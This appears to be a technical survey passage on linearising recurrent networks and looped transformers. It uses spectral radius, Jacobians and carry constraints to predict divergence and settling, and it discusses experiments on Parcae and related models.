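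Features that cause switches are the hardest to summarise. In the hand-built addition network, when the current number is 0.7 and its mark is 0, n is -0.3. A slightly larger mark would change nothing, so the mark's gain is 0. With the mark at 1, its gain is 1. Neither gain predicts that switching the mark from 0 to 1 adds 0.7 to the output, but changing the mark and rerunning the network shows this effect.

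In the JSLDS, the input matrix switches too. At each of the eight expansion points in the memory task, Smith and colleagues found that a pulse had practically no effect unless it would flip an output. If a channel holds +1, another +1 pulse does nothing and a -1 pulse reverses it. Averaging over the expansion points would give every pulse half the effect of a flip, which is wrong at all eight. (Each channel has separate inputs for +1 and -1. With a single input, a linear expansion would have to give the two pulses equal and opposite effects.)

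The product of Jacobians is also only an approximation of the JSLDS's sensitivity, because a disturbance to the state can move the next expansion point. Differentiating through the expansion network as well would include this effect.

As the earlier pair of alternating matrices showed, a switching system can be unstable even if each of its matrices is stable on its own. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) describes the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that any order of switching between the matrices can produce. If it is below 1, every disturbance dies out. A value above 1 doesn't prove that a particular network is unstable, because the network may never switch in the order that causes growth.

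Without input, one of Brenner and Koppe's copying networks settles into a 100-step cycle that passes through two regions, with largest eigenvalues of about 0.992 and 1.005. If the first applied for the whole cycle, it would shrink a disturbance by 55%, while the second would increase it by 65%. Over the actual cycle, growth and decay balance on average.

### An explanation or a replacement

A JSLDS describes the network trained with it, which may work differently from the network someone originally wanted to explain. When Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, co-training replaced its stable points and saddles with the eight marginally stable points, so a description of the co-trained network would have been wrong about the original.

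To explain an existing network, one could freeze its weights and train only the expansion network. Freezing the weights would give up the main advantage of co-training, which is that the network can change to suit its linearisation. A large remaining error would suggest that switching between fixed points describes the network poorly, or that the expansion network had not learned to choose them well.

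Smith and colleagues do not compare task performance with and without co-training, so its effect on accuracy is unclear. They suggest that the added regularisation might improve performance on new data, but say that this needs larger studies. The description is also more complicated than a single A and B, because a nonlinear network still selects the expansion points and sometimes produces clusters of slightly different points where one would be enough.

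For networks with few ReLU units, the linear regions describe the network exactly. But if the original was a GRU or had more nonlinear units, such a network is still a replacement for it. Tamura and Tanaka trained their reduced networks to follow the states of the larger ones, yet on the three-bit memory task the reduced networks had about 41% of the expected saddle points, while the larger ones had 28%. The reduced networks' task error also generally remained higher.

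A network with few nonlinear units can still have many transition matrices. Tamura and Tanaka prove that, under mild conditions, every isolated fixed point requires its own region. The textbook solution to three-bit memory has 27 fixed points, eight of them stable, so a network that reproduced it in full would have at least 27 transition matrices. Each input could then have a different gain in every region.

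## Looped language models: predicting divergence from the linear part of the update

We can also get a single transition matrix from a nonlinear network by ignoring the nonlinear part of its update. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) do this in *Parcae* for looped language models, whose latent state often explodes during training. A rough linear system may be good enough for their purpose, which is to predict the explosion rather than to measure what each input contributes.

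### How a looped transformer works

An ordinary transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer runs some of those layers several times, which adds computation but no weights. *LoopCoder* describes a large looped model for computer code, trained on more than 12 trillion tokens, and identifies severe training instability as an obstacle to earlier attempts.

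The models that Prairie and colleagues study have three parts. The prelude, a few ordinary layers, turns the text into a vector e for each token. The recurrent block then repeatedly updates a latent state h, which also has one vector per token and starts as random noise. The coda, also made of ordinary layers, turns the last state into a prediction of the next token. The block receives the same e at every loop, so its input is constant, as in Tab-TRM. The number of loops is drawn at random during training, with a mean of 8 in most of the models.

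Without this repeated input, the state of a stable linear system would decay to zero whatever the text was. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear loops. For almost all weights, a loop that receives the text only at the start has isolated fixed points that do not depend on the text. The text can then affect the settled state only by determining which of these points the network reaches.

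In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four trained models for 128 loops. The three that re-inject the input settled, while Ouro, which does not re-inject it, kept drifting. But Ouro also places its normalisation differently, and in untrained networks this placement prevented settling even with re-injection.

### Separating out the linear part

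Earlier looped models inject the input either by adding e to h or by joining the two vectors and multiplying them by a learned matrix. Either way, the block receives

x = A h + B e.

With addition, A and B are both the identity matrix. With joining, or concatenation, they are the two halves of the learned matrix. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so x passes straight through the block and the layers add to it:

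h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e).

The equation is exact when it includes R, the total that the attention and other layers add. Prairie and colleagues drop R, which leaves a standard linear system with a constant input, and use the spectral radius of A to predict whether the state will explode.

With addition, the spectral radius is exactly 1, and the simplified state gains another e at every loop, so h(T) = h(0) + T e. With concatenation, training can give A any spectral radius, so "unconstrained" describes this design more accurately than "unstable", the label Prairie and colleagues use. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in three trained models that use concatenation. They show that a large random A usually starts with a spectral radius below 1. Their formula gives about 0.82 under Xavier initialisation, a common rule for setting starting weights.

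### Dropping a term and linearising it

A Jacobian would keep the first-order effect of R. For a small disturbance to the state, it is

J = A + ∂R/∂h,

where ∂R/∂h is the Jacobian of R alone. Dropping R leaves only A, which can be a poor guide to small disturbances. In these examples with a single latent number, tanh stands in for the transformer layers.

| Update of h | A | Fixed point | Jacobian there | What the state does |
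|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + 0.5 - tanh(h) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Settles |
| 0.5h - 3 tanh(h) | 0.5 | 0 | -2.5 | Ends up alternating between 1.92 and -1.92 |
| 1.2h + 0.5 - tanh(h) | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.63 | Settles from 0, grows without limit from 3 |

The first network settles, even though its linear part alone would grow without bound. The second has a stable linear part but never settles. Its state stays bounded, though, and Prairie and colleagues set out to predict unbounded growth.

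Dropping R works better for that purpose because normalisation bounds R, as it bounds the corrections in Tab-TRM. By Buehlmaier's result for a similar design, the state then stays bounded if A keeps only part of it at each loop. Suppose instead that A has a mode with an eigenvalue λ above 1, and that B e and R together can change the state's component along that mode by at most c per loop. Once the component is larger than c/(λ - 1), the layers cannot stop it from growing. For λ = 1.05 and c = 1, the threshold is 20. Below the threshold, the layers may keep the component bounded, as they do in the third example when the state starts at 0.

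The linear part of the update is a good approximation when the state is very large, whereas the Jacobian at a fixed point is accurate only near that point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on the spectral radius of the whole loop's Jacobian.

### What happened in training

Prairie and colleagues trained three kinds of looped model at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The first left A unconstrained. The second added an older remedy, normalising the state inside the loop. The third, their own design called Parcae, keeps the spectral radius of A below 1.

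| Learning rate | Unconstrained A | With normalised state | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Converged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0004 | Diverged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0006 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.0008 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.001 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |

In the models with an unconstrained A, diverging runs learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and converging runs stayed below 1. This fits the prediction, but only one of the five runs in that column converged. A high learning rate could also enlarge A and independently disrupt the rest of the network.

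Changing A directly gives stronger evidence. When Prairie and colleagues turned a transformer with 140 million parameters into a looped model with an unconstrained A, training diverged. Constraining A, with no other change, made it converge.

Blayney and colleagues replaced A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number. They trained versions with values between 0.25 and 1, using at most 16 loops. With the value at 1, the state kept growing in longer runs and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops, while the stable versions kept a consistent perplexity.

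Yet the version with a value of 1 did train. In *Exact Input Writes Improve Stable Looped Language Models*, Benhao Huang (2026) also trained a loop of the form h + R(h, e), whose linear part has a spectral radius of 1, on 500 million tokens. It did not diverge, though its final loss was 3.79, against 3.68 for Parcae. The full loop can settle without a spectral radius below 1, as the first example in the table of updates does. Blayney and colleagues call this condition necessary for convergence, but that is true only of the linear system.

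### Keeping every entry of A between 0 and 1

Parcae makes A diagonal, so each latent number keeps a fixed fraction of its own previous value. The fraction for latent number i is

A_i = exp(-Δ_i a_i), with a_i = exp(p_i).

Training can set p_i to any value, but a_i is always positive. The learned step size Δ_i is also positive, so A_i lies between 0 and 1. With Δ_i = 1 and a_i = 0.5, for example, the latent number keeps 61% of its value at each loop. The linear part of the update, which keeps a fraction of the old state, is called the carry.

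A diagonal matrix is also normal, so the carry alone can't enlarge a disturbance even temporarily. But a diagonal carry can't mix latent numbers or rotate the state, so any mixing or rotation must come from R.

The formula for A comes from a continuous-time system that holds its input constant during each loop. Prairie and colleagues use the exact solution for A but a simpler approximation for the input, multiplying a learned matrix by Δ. Benhao Huang used the exact solution for the input too, which lowered the loss from 2.929 to 2.914 at 140 million parameters and by only 0.001 at 370 million. The learned matrix is unconstrained, so both versions can represent the same updates, and any benefit comes from easier training. Huang's rerun of the original version replicated the basic result, with a slightly lower loss than the 2.948 implied by the published model's perplexity.

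### Where the improvements came from

Prairie and colleagues report up to 6.3% lower validation perplexity than earlier looped models of the same size trained on the same data. Perplexity fell from 14.23 to 13.59 at 100 million parameters and from 10.76 to 10.09 at 350 million. The earlier models in this comparison normalised their state, so they did converge.

Besides constraining A, Parcae draws a separate number of loops for each text, whereas the older recipe draws one number for each small batch of texts. When Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae with the older sampling, its perplexity was 13.81 at 100 million parameters and 10.40 at 350 million. The new sampling therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement at the smaller size and nearly half at the larger.

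They also added their changes one at a time to the 140-million-parameter transformer they had turned into a looped model. The table gives the validation loss after one and eight loops, and the score after eight loops on Core, a set of 22 language tasks where random guessing scores 0.

| Model | Loss, 1 loop | Loss, 8 loops | Core, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained A | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
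| Constrained A | 8.99 | 2.97 | 13.2 |
| With sampling per text | 3.38 | 2.98 | 14.0 |
| With normalised input as well | 3.28 | 2.95 | 14.0 |

At eight loops, the model works only with the constraint, and the other changes have small effects. At one loop, nearly all of the improvement comes from the sampling.

At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 28.44 on Core, 2.99 points more than an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. On Core-Extended, which has 46 tasks, it scored 17.08, a gain of 1.18. These gains reflect the effect of looping as a whole, including the extra computation. Both models have 24 layers, but Parcae runs its middle eight layers eight times, making 80 layer passes in total. Prairie and colleagues also compared looped and unlooped models with equal training computation. The looped models scored higher on Core at the largest budgets, by 1.2 points at 140 million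 parameters and 2.0 at 370 million, but lower at several smaller budgets.

### A failure that the spectral radius missed

The first 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae model trained normally for about 150,000 steps, and then its state exploded. The constraint on A was in place, and the largest singular values of A and B had stayed low throughout. Prairie and colleagues traced the state through the network and found that it jumped at the first loop and hardly grew after that. The transformer layers in the loop had little effect on the jump. A single layer in the prelude was producing enormous values of e, which B passed into the state.

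A stable linear system can't prevent this, because its state is proportional to its input. A spectral radius below 1 limits how much the loop amplifies e, but not how large e is. Normalising e before the loop fixed the problem.

Parcae models also had sudden spikes in their training loss when every text in a small batch used the same number of loops. Sampling the number of loops separately for each text removed the spikes, with no change to the constraint on A. The spectral radius of A is therefore a useful warning sign for one kind of instability, and constraining it is a good design rule, but keeping it below 1 does not guarantee stable training.

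The spectrum may not explain how a trained model improves from loop to loop either. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss falls exponentially with the number of loops and levels off near the average number used in training. They suggest, as speculation, a parallel with stable linear systems, which also converge exponentially. But the loss falls more slowly in models trained with more loops, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to that number. The carry could explain this only if its entries moved closer to 1 in those models. Comparing the entries with the fitted rates would test this.

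### Why the linear part does not give an input's influence

All the entries of Parcae's A are below 1, so the steady-state formula (I - A)^-1 B e does give the limit of the simplified system. This avoids the problem with Tab-TRM's eigenvalue of 1.44, but the simplified system is not the network. If the full loop settles at h*, then

h* = (I - A)^-1 (B e + R(h*, e)).

The steady-state formula leaves out R(h*, e), which changes whenever e does. In the designs where the block reads x = A h + B e, let K be the Jacobian of R with respect to x. A small change in e then moves the settled state by

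(I - (I + K) A)^-1 (I + K) B

times that change. K appears twice because the layers respond to the input directly and also to the state that the input has already altered. The table shows the result for a single latent number with A = 0.5 and B = 1.

| K | Jacobian of the loop | True settled effect | (I - A)^-1 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| -0.4 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 2 |
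| -1.2 | -0.1 | -0.18 | 2 |

The full loop is stable in every row, but the formula can give a quarter of the correct value, more than double it, or a value with the wrong sign.

In a language model, the formula also omits interactions between tokens inside the loop. A and B act on each token's vector separately, and only the attention layers, which are part of R, move information between tokens. If a change in one word leaves another token's e unchanged, the simplified system predicts no effect on that token's state after any number of loops, even if attention in the full loop changes that state considerably.

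## A small looped transformer: the linear part compared with the whole loop

Prairie and colleagues used the spectral radius of A to predict whether a looped language model's state would explode. Buehlmaier examined how much the same number reveals about a loop that doesn't explode, using networks small enough for the full Jacobian to be computed and compared with A directly. The update is

h(t+1) = A h(t) + f(h(t), e),

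where A is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, as in Parcae, and f is everything that the attention and feed-forward layers add.

The networks have at most 32 latent numbers per token in the training experiments and up to 256 in the tests with random weights. They use layer normalisation, whereas Parcae uses RMSNorm. The input e reaches the state only through the layers, without a separate B e term, and is not normalised before the loop. Training uses a fixed number of loops in all but one experiment. A variant closer to Parcae, with the B e term, the learned step size and the normalised input, gave the same main result on the memory task described below. It is unclear whether any of the results hold for large language models.

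### How fast the loop settles

Buehlmaier created ten networks with random weights and ran each with five different carries, using the same carry for every latent number. Whenever a network settled, Buehlmaier compared the carry with the spectral radius and largest singular value of J, the Jacobian of the full loop at the fixed point. The largest singular value is the most that a single loop can enlarge a disturbance. At a carry of 0.3, the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and the largest singular value averaged 1.88. By itself, this carry would shrink every disturbance to 30% of its size at each loop. In the full loop, some disturbances nearly double at first, and the slowest to fade eventually shrink by only about 16% per loop.

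The table converts the carry and the average spectral radius into time constants, measured in loops.

| Carry | Spectral radius of the full loop | Time constant from the carry | Time constant from the full loop | Networks that did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.841 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.947 | 2.8 | 18 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 9.5 | 38 | 2 of 10 |
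| 0.95 | 0.988 | 19 | 83 | 2 of 10 |

The loop takes four to seven times as long to settle as we would estimate from the carry alone, because the layers also pass on part of each disturbance.

The carry gives the exact decay rate for a disturbance that adds the same number to every entry of a token's state. Layer normalisation subtracts that number before the layers can respond, so only the carry acts on the disturbance, shrinking it by the same factor at each loop. The readout also starts with a layer normalisation, which removes whatever is left, so the disturbance has no effect on the prediction.

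Raising the carry also makes the layers less sensitive, because it makes the state larger. At a fixed point, the layers replace exactly what the carry loses. A constant update of 2 therefore settles at 4 with a carry of 0.5 and at 20 with a carry of 0.9. The transformer's state grows in much the same way because normalisation keeps the layers' output at a similar size. The sensitivity of layer normalisation is inversely proportional to the scale of its input, so the layers respond less to a disturbance when the state is larger. In one network, the largest factor by which the layers alone could stretch a disturbance fell from 1.63 at a carry of 0.3 to 0.12 at 0.95. This is why the largest one-step amplification of the whole loop falls as the carry rises, to an average of 1.07 at a carry of 0.9.

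The settling time can also change with width while the carry stays the same. A network has settled when one loop changes its state by less than a billionth of the state's length. With a carry of 0.9, the networks that settled took about 1,200 loops on average at a width of 32 and 4,800 at a width of 256. The linear part alone would need about 200 loops at either width.

The largest carry is a better guide when one latent number is much slower than the rest. With 31 carries at 0.5 and one at 0.99, the full loop had a spectral radius of 0.991 and settled after 1,535 loops, compared with 168 when all the carries were 0.5.

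Even the full Jacobian's eigenvalues don't show how much one token influences another. Each token in these networks depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular, with one diagonal block per token. Its eigenvalues come only from the diagonal blocks, as in the triangular two-feature system. The blocks that connect different tokens can change the size of a gain or cause temporary growth, but they affect the eigenvalues only by moving the fixed point.

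### Networks that never settled

At each carry, one or two of the ten networks had states that were still moving after 20,000 loops, by 0.01% to 10% of the state's length per loop. This movement had stopped shrinking, though the networks might still settle eventually. In a larger test at a carry of 0.9, 17 of 100 networks failed to settle at a width of 32, and 29 of 100 failed at a width of 256.

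Buehlmaier's result shows that a carry below 1 guarantees a bounded state and a fixed point, but not that the loop reaches that point. The constraint is still useful. When Buehlmaier removed it and trained at a high learning rate, the carry rose to 1.84 and the state's length to about 9,600. The loss stayed finite because the readout normalises the state, so the loss curve alone would not have shown this growth.

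*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped transformer whose state, for some inputs, keeps oscillating in a small region around a fixed point. Damping moves the state only part of the way to its new value. The paper proves that this can stop the oscillations near the fixed point if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a real part below 1. For example, moving halfway turns an eigenvalue of -1.5 into 0.5 + 0.5 × (-1.5) = -0.25, so the oscillation decays quickly.

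Some papers nevertheless infer convergence from the carry. *RD-ViT* (Renjie He, 2026) describes a looped transformer that labels the structures in heart scans. Its carry has a spectral radius of about 0.36, and the paper treats any value below 1 as enough to make the loop a contraction. A contraction brings any two states closer together with each update, so it would converge from any starting state.

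But the same passage says that a contraction proof needs a stricter condition, which is that the spectral radius of A and L add up to less than 1. Here L is the most that the layers can stretch the difference between two states. With a carry of 0.36, L would have to be below 0.64, and Renjie He never measures it. A larger L doesn't rule out convergence, since Buehlmaier's network with a carry of 0.3 settled even though its layers could stretch a small disturbance 1.63-fold at the fixed point. Still, RD-ViT's carry isn't enough to show that the loop converges. There may be another problem, because RD-ViT's formula adds the output of a whole transformer block. If that output includes the usual skip connections, which pass the state straight through, the effective carry is 1.36.

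The evidence from longer runs is also ambiguous. RD-ViT was trained with eight loops, and its accuracy stays flat up to 16, which could mean that its state converged or that its halting mechanism stopped the state from changing. This mechanism freezes each image patch once it has been processed enough, and by the end of training the average patch used only about 1.4 effective loops. Renjie He also trained a version without halting, and measuring how far its state moves between loops 8 and 16 would be a better test of convergence.

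In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a milder claim about a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. They use Parcae's constraint to argue that the state stays bounded, and call the resulting predictions "provably stable". Within one loop, the bound holds as long as normalisation limits what the layers add, but a bounded state can still be wrong or keep moving without settling.

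The linear part can also look unstable when the full loop is stable. Labovich trained small looped transformers on Sudoku, with a learned matrix that multiplies the old state before the layers read it. In one, this matrix had a spectral radius of 3.90, but the full loop reached a steady state on four of five puzzles, with an average spectral radius of 0.96. This design normalises the state after the layers have added to it. When Labovich left the normalisation's derivative out of the Jacobian, the spectral radius was 39.1.

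### Whether the network needs its carry

Buehlmaier also tested whether networks use the carry as memory. In the copy task, a sequence starts with a symbol, followed by k blanks and a query, and the network must output the symbol at the query. Each position can attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol moves one position per loop and needs k + 1 loops to reach the query. With 14 symbols, guessing is right about 7% of the time.

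The layers have to move information between positions, because the carry acts on each position separately. When Buehlmaier stopped the layers from reading the state, so that only the carry connected one loop to the next, accuracy fell to chance.

Further networks used either a learned carry, which started at 0.5, or a carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0. Training raised k from 2 to 6 in stages. The table gives the accuracy after eight loops at k = 6.

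| Carry | Trained with 8 loops | Trained with 7 to 16 loops, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.00 | 0.94 and 0.66 (two runs) |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Fixed at 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Fixed at 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 to 0.11 (four runs) |

With a fixed number of loops, a network can learn the task without any carry. Nine of ten repeat runs with a carry of 0 succeeded, and the tenth did after a change of learning rate, starting weights or batch order. But the network trained with a learned carry depends on having one. When Buehlmaier set its carry to 0 without retraining, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and setting the carry to 0.5 restored it.

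The size of the coefficient does not show this. The largest learned carry ended at 0.49, which preserves only about 1% of a value over six loops, so it looks unimportant for memory. The derivative of the loss with respect to the carry was also small, at around 0.00001 once the network had solved the task. But training pushes the derivative towards zero for every weight, including those the network relies on most, so a small value shows only that a tiny change in the carry makes little difference to the loss.

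The collapse after zeroing also leaves the carry's role unclear. Zeroing removes any information that the carry was preserving, but it also shrinks the state, and the other weights have adapted to the state's usual size. At a fixed point, with the same output from the layers, a carry of 0.5 makes the state twice as large as it would be with no carry. Setting the carry to 0 and doubling the layers' output would roughly restore the size but not the memory. If accuracy recovered, the change in size would be the likely cause of the collapse.

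The same distinction applies to input features. Removing driver age from a trained pricing network shows how much that network relies on it, while retraining without driver age shows whether the other features can make up for the loss. A network could rely heavily on a feature that the others can fully replace after retraining.

When the number of loops varied during training, networks with a carry of 0.02 or 0 failed to learn the task. One more run with a carry of 0 and a lower learning rate reached only 0.20. The need for a carry therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task. Buehlmaier suspects that the carry makes training easier, much as skip connections do in deep networks, since the learned carry again stayed close to its starting value. But the six failed runs don't rule out another explanation, that networks with such small carries can't represent a solution that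 works at every depth.

Training does move the carry when a task gives it a direct reason to. In another experiment, the network had to multiply each of 16 constant inputs by its own finite-horizon gain,

1 + a + a^2 + ... + a^7,

with a between 0.3 and 0.9. The learned carries had a correlation of 0.92 with the target values of a. However, the carries with the highest targets stopped at 0.74, short of 0.9. Over eight loops, a carry of 0.74 gives a gain of 3.5, whereas the task required 5.7, so the layers had to supply the rest. Even on a task designed around gains, calculating them from A alone would give an answer almost 40% too low.

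### An answer that lasts for a few loops

The network trained with eight loops works only when run for about that many. On the copy task with k = 6, its accuracy is 1.00 after 8 loops, 0.89 after 9 and 0.42 after 10. From 12 loops on, accuracy is at chance, including after the state has settled.

The network also fails with fewer than seven loops, which is unavoidable because the symbol has not yet reached the query. The later failure is more surprising because the input enters again at every loop, so the first position could keep sending the symbol on. But training scored only the state after eight loops, so it did not reward keeping the answer available for longer.

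The trained network gives its answer after eight loops, while its state is still passing through a region where some disturbances can grow. Buehlmaier computed the Jacobian for two test inputs and found spectral radii of 1.24 and 1.66 at that state. At the fixed point, training had lowered the spectral radius from 0.84 to 0.72 and 0.73.

The steady-state gain of the full loop, (I - J)^-1 J_inp, is valid at the settled state because the spectral radius is below 1. But the trained readout can't recover the symbol from that state, so the gain doesn't explain the network's correct answers. A new readout trained on settled states might recover it, but would make different predictions from the network being explained.

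Using the Jacobian from the eighth loop in the same formula doesn't solve the problem, because the state at that loop is not a fixed point. Finding the effect requires either following it through the Jacobians of all eight loops or rerunning the network with a different symbol.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove a more general version of this limitation. Once a loop has reached a fixed point, its Jacobian is the same at every later step and places no constraint on the computation that came before. Some of their networks also lose correct answers as the loop continues. On sequences of 32 numbers, networks that keep a running total modulo 60 got 74% of positions right after 16 loops and 5% after 48.

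### What a settled state retains

Labovich shows that an input's influence on a settled state depends on when the input enters the loop. If it enters only at the start and the state converges to a stable fixed point, the derivative of the state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially to zero. If it enters on every pass, the derivative converges to the steady-state gain of the full loop, and the starting state loses its local influence.

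For example, if the update is h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + u, adding 1 to the starting state changes the state after ten loops by about 0.001, while adding 1 to u changes it by almost 2.

A settled state can depend on the input without containing the right answer. Two of Labovich's Sudoku networks had the same design but different learning rates. One settled on all five test puzzles, with an average spectral radius of 0.96, and solved 21% of a separate set of hard puzzles. The other settled on four of the five, with an average spectral radius of 0.97, and solved none of the hard puzzles. The best network in the same comparison solved 37% of the hard puzzles but settled on only two of the five test puzzles.

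### When the settled state matters

Varying the number of loops during training makes the settled state more relevant if the range includes loop counts high enough for the state to settle, because the readout then has to work on settled states as well.

Logan (2026, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*) trained a language model of 57 million parameters that receives its input again at every loop. The number of loops varied around 8 during training, with a maximum of 32. By the 16th loop, another loop hardly changed the predictions. The loss was 3.20 after 8 loops and stayed there up to 32. In a smaller model trained with exactly four loops, the loss rose from 1.97 after 4 loops to 2.50 after 16.

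Buehlmaier's network with a learned carry was trained with 7 to 16 loops. It was accurate across that range but deteriorated outside it. The network trained with eight loops needed another 56 to 64 loops to settle. If the network trained with 7 to 16 loops was similarly slow, it never settled during training, which would explain why varying the number of loops didn't keep it accurate on longer runs.

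A state can also settle where the readout doesn't work. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained language models that ran each block of layers exactly twice, then tested them with more passes. The normalised layers and readout respond only to the state's direction, which changed less with each pass. Yet in one model the loss rose from 2.92 after two passes to 4.06 after six. When training varied the number of passes between two and four, the direction also settled, but the loss rose only from 2.91 after three passes to 2.95 after eight.

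Even in a network trained this way, some tokens may not settle within the number of loops used for a prediction. In Logan's model, the median token had settled by about the sixth loop, but roughly one in ten was still changing at the eighth. For those tokens, the steady-state gain describes a later state than the one that produces an eight-loop prediction.
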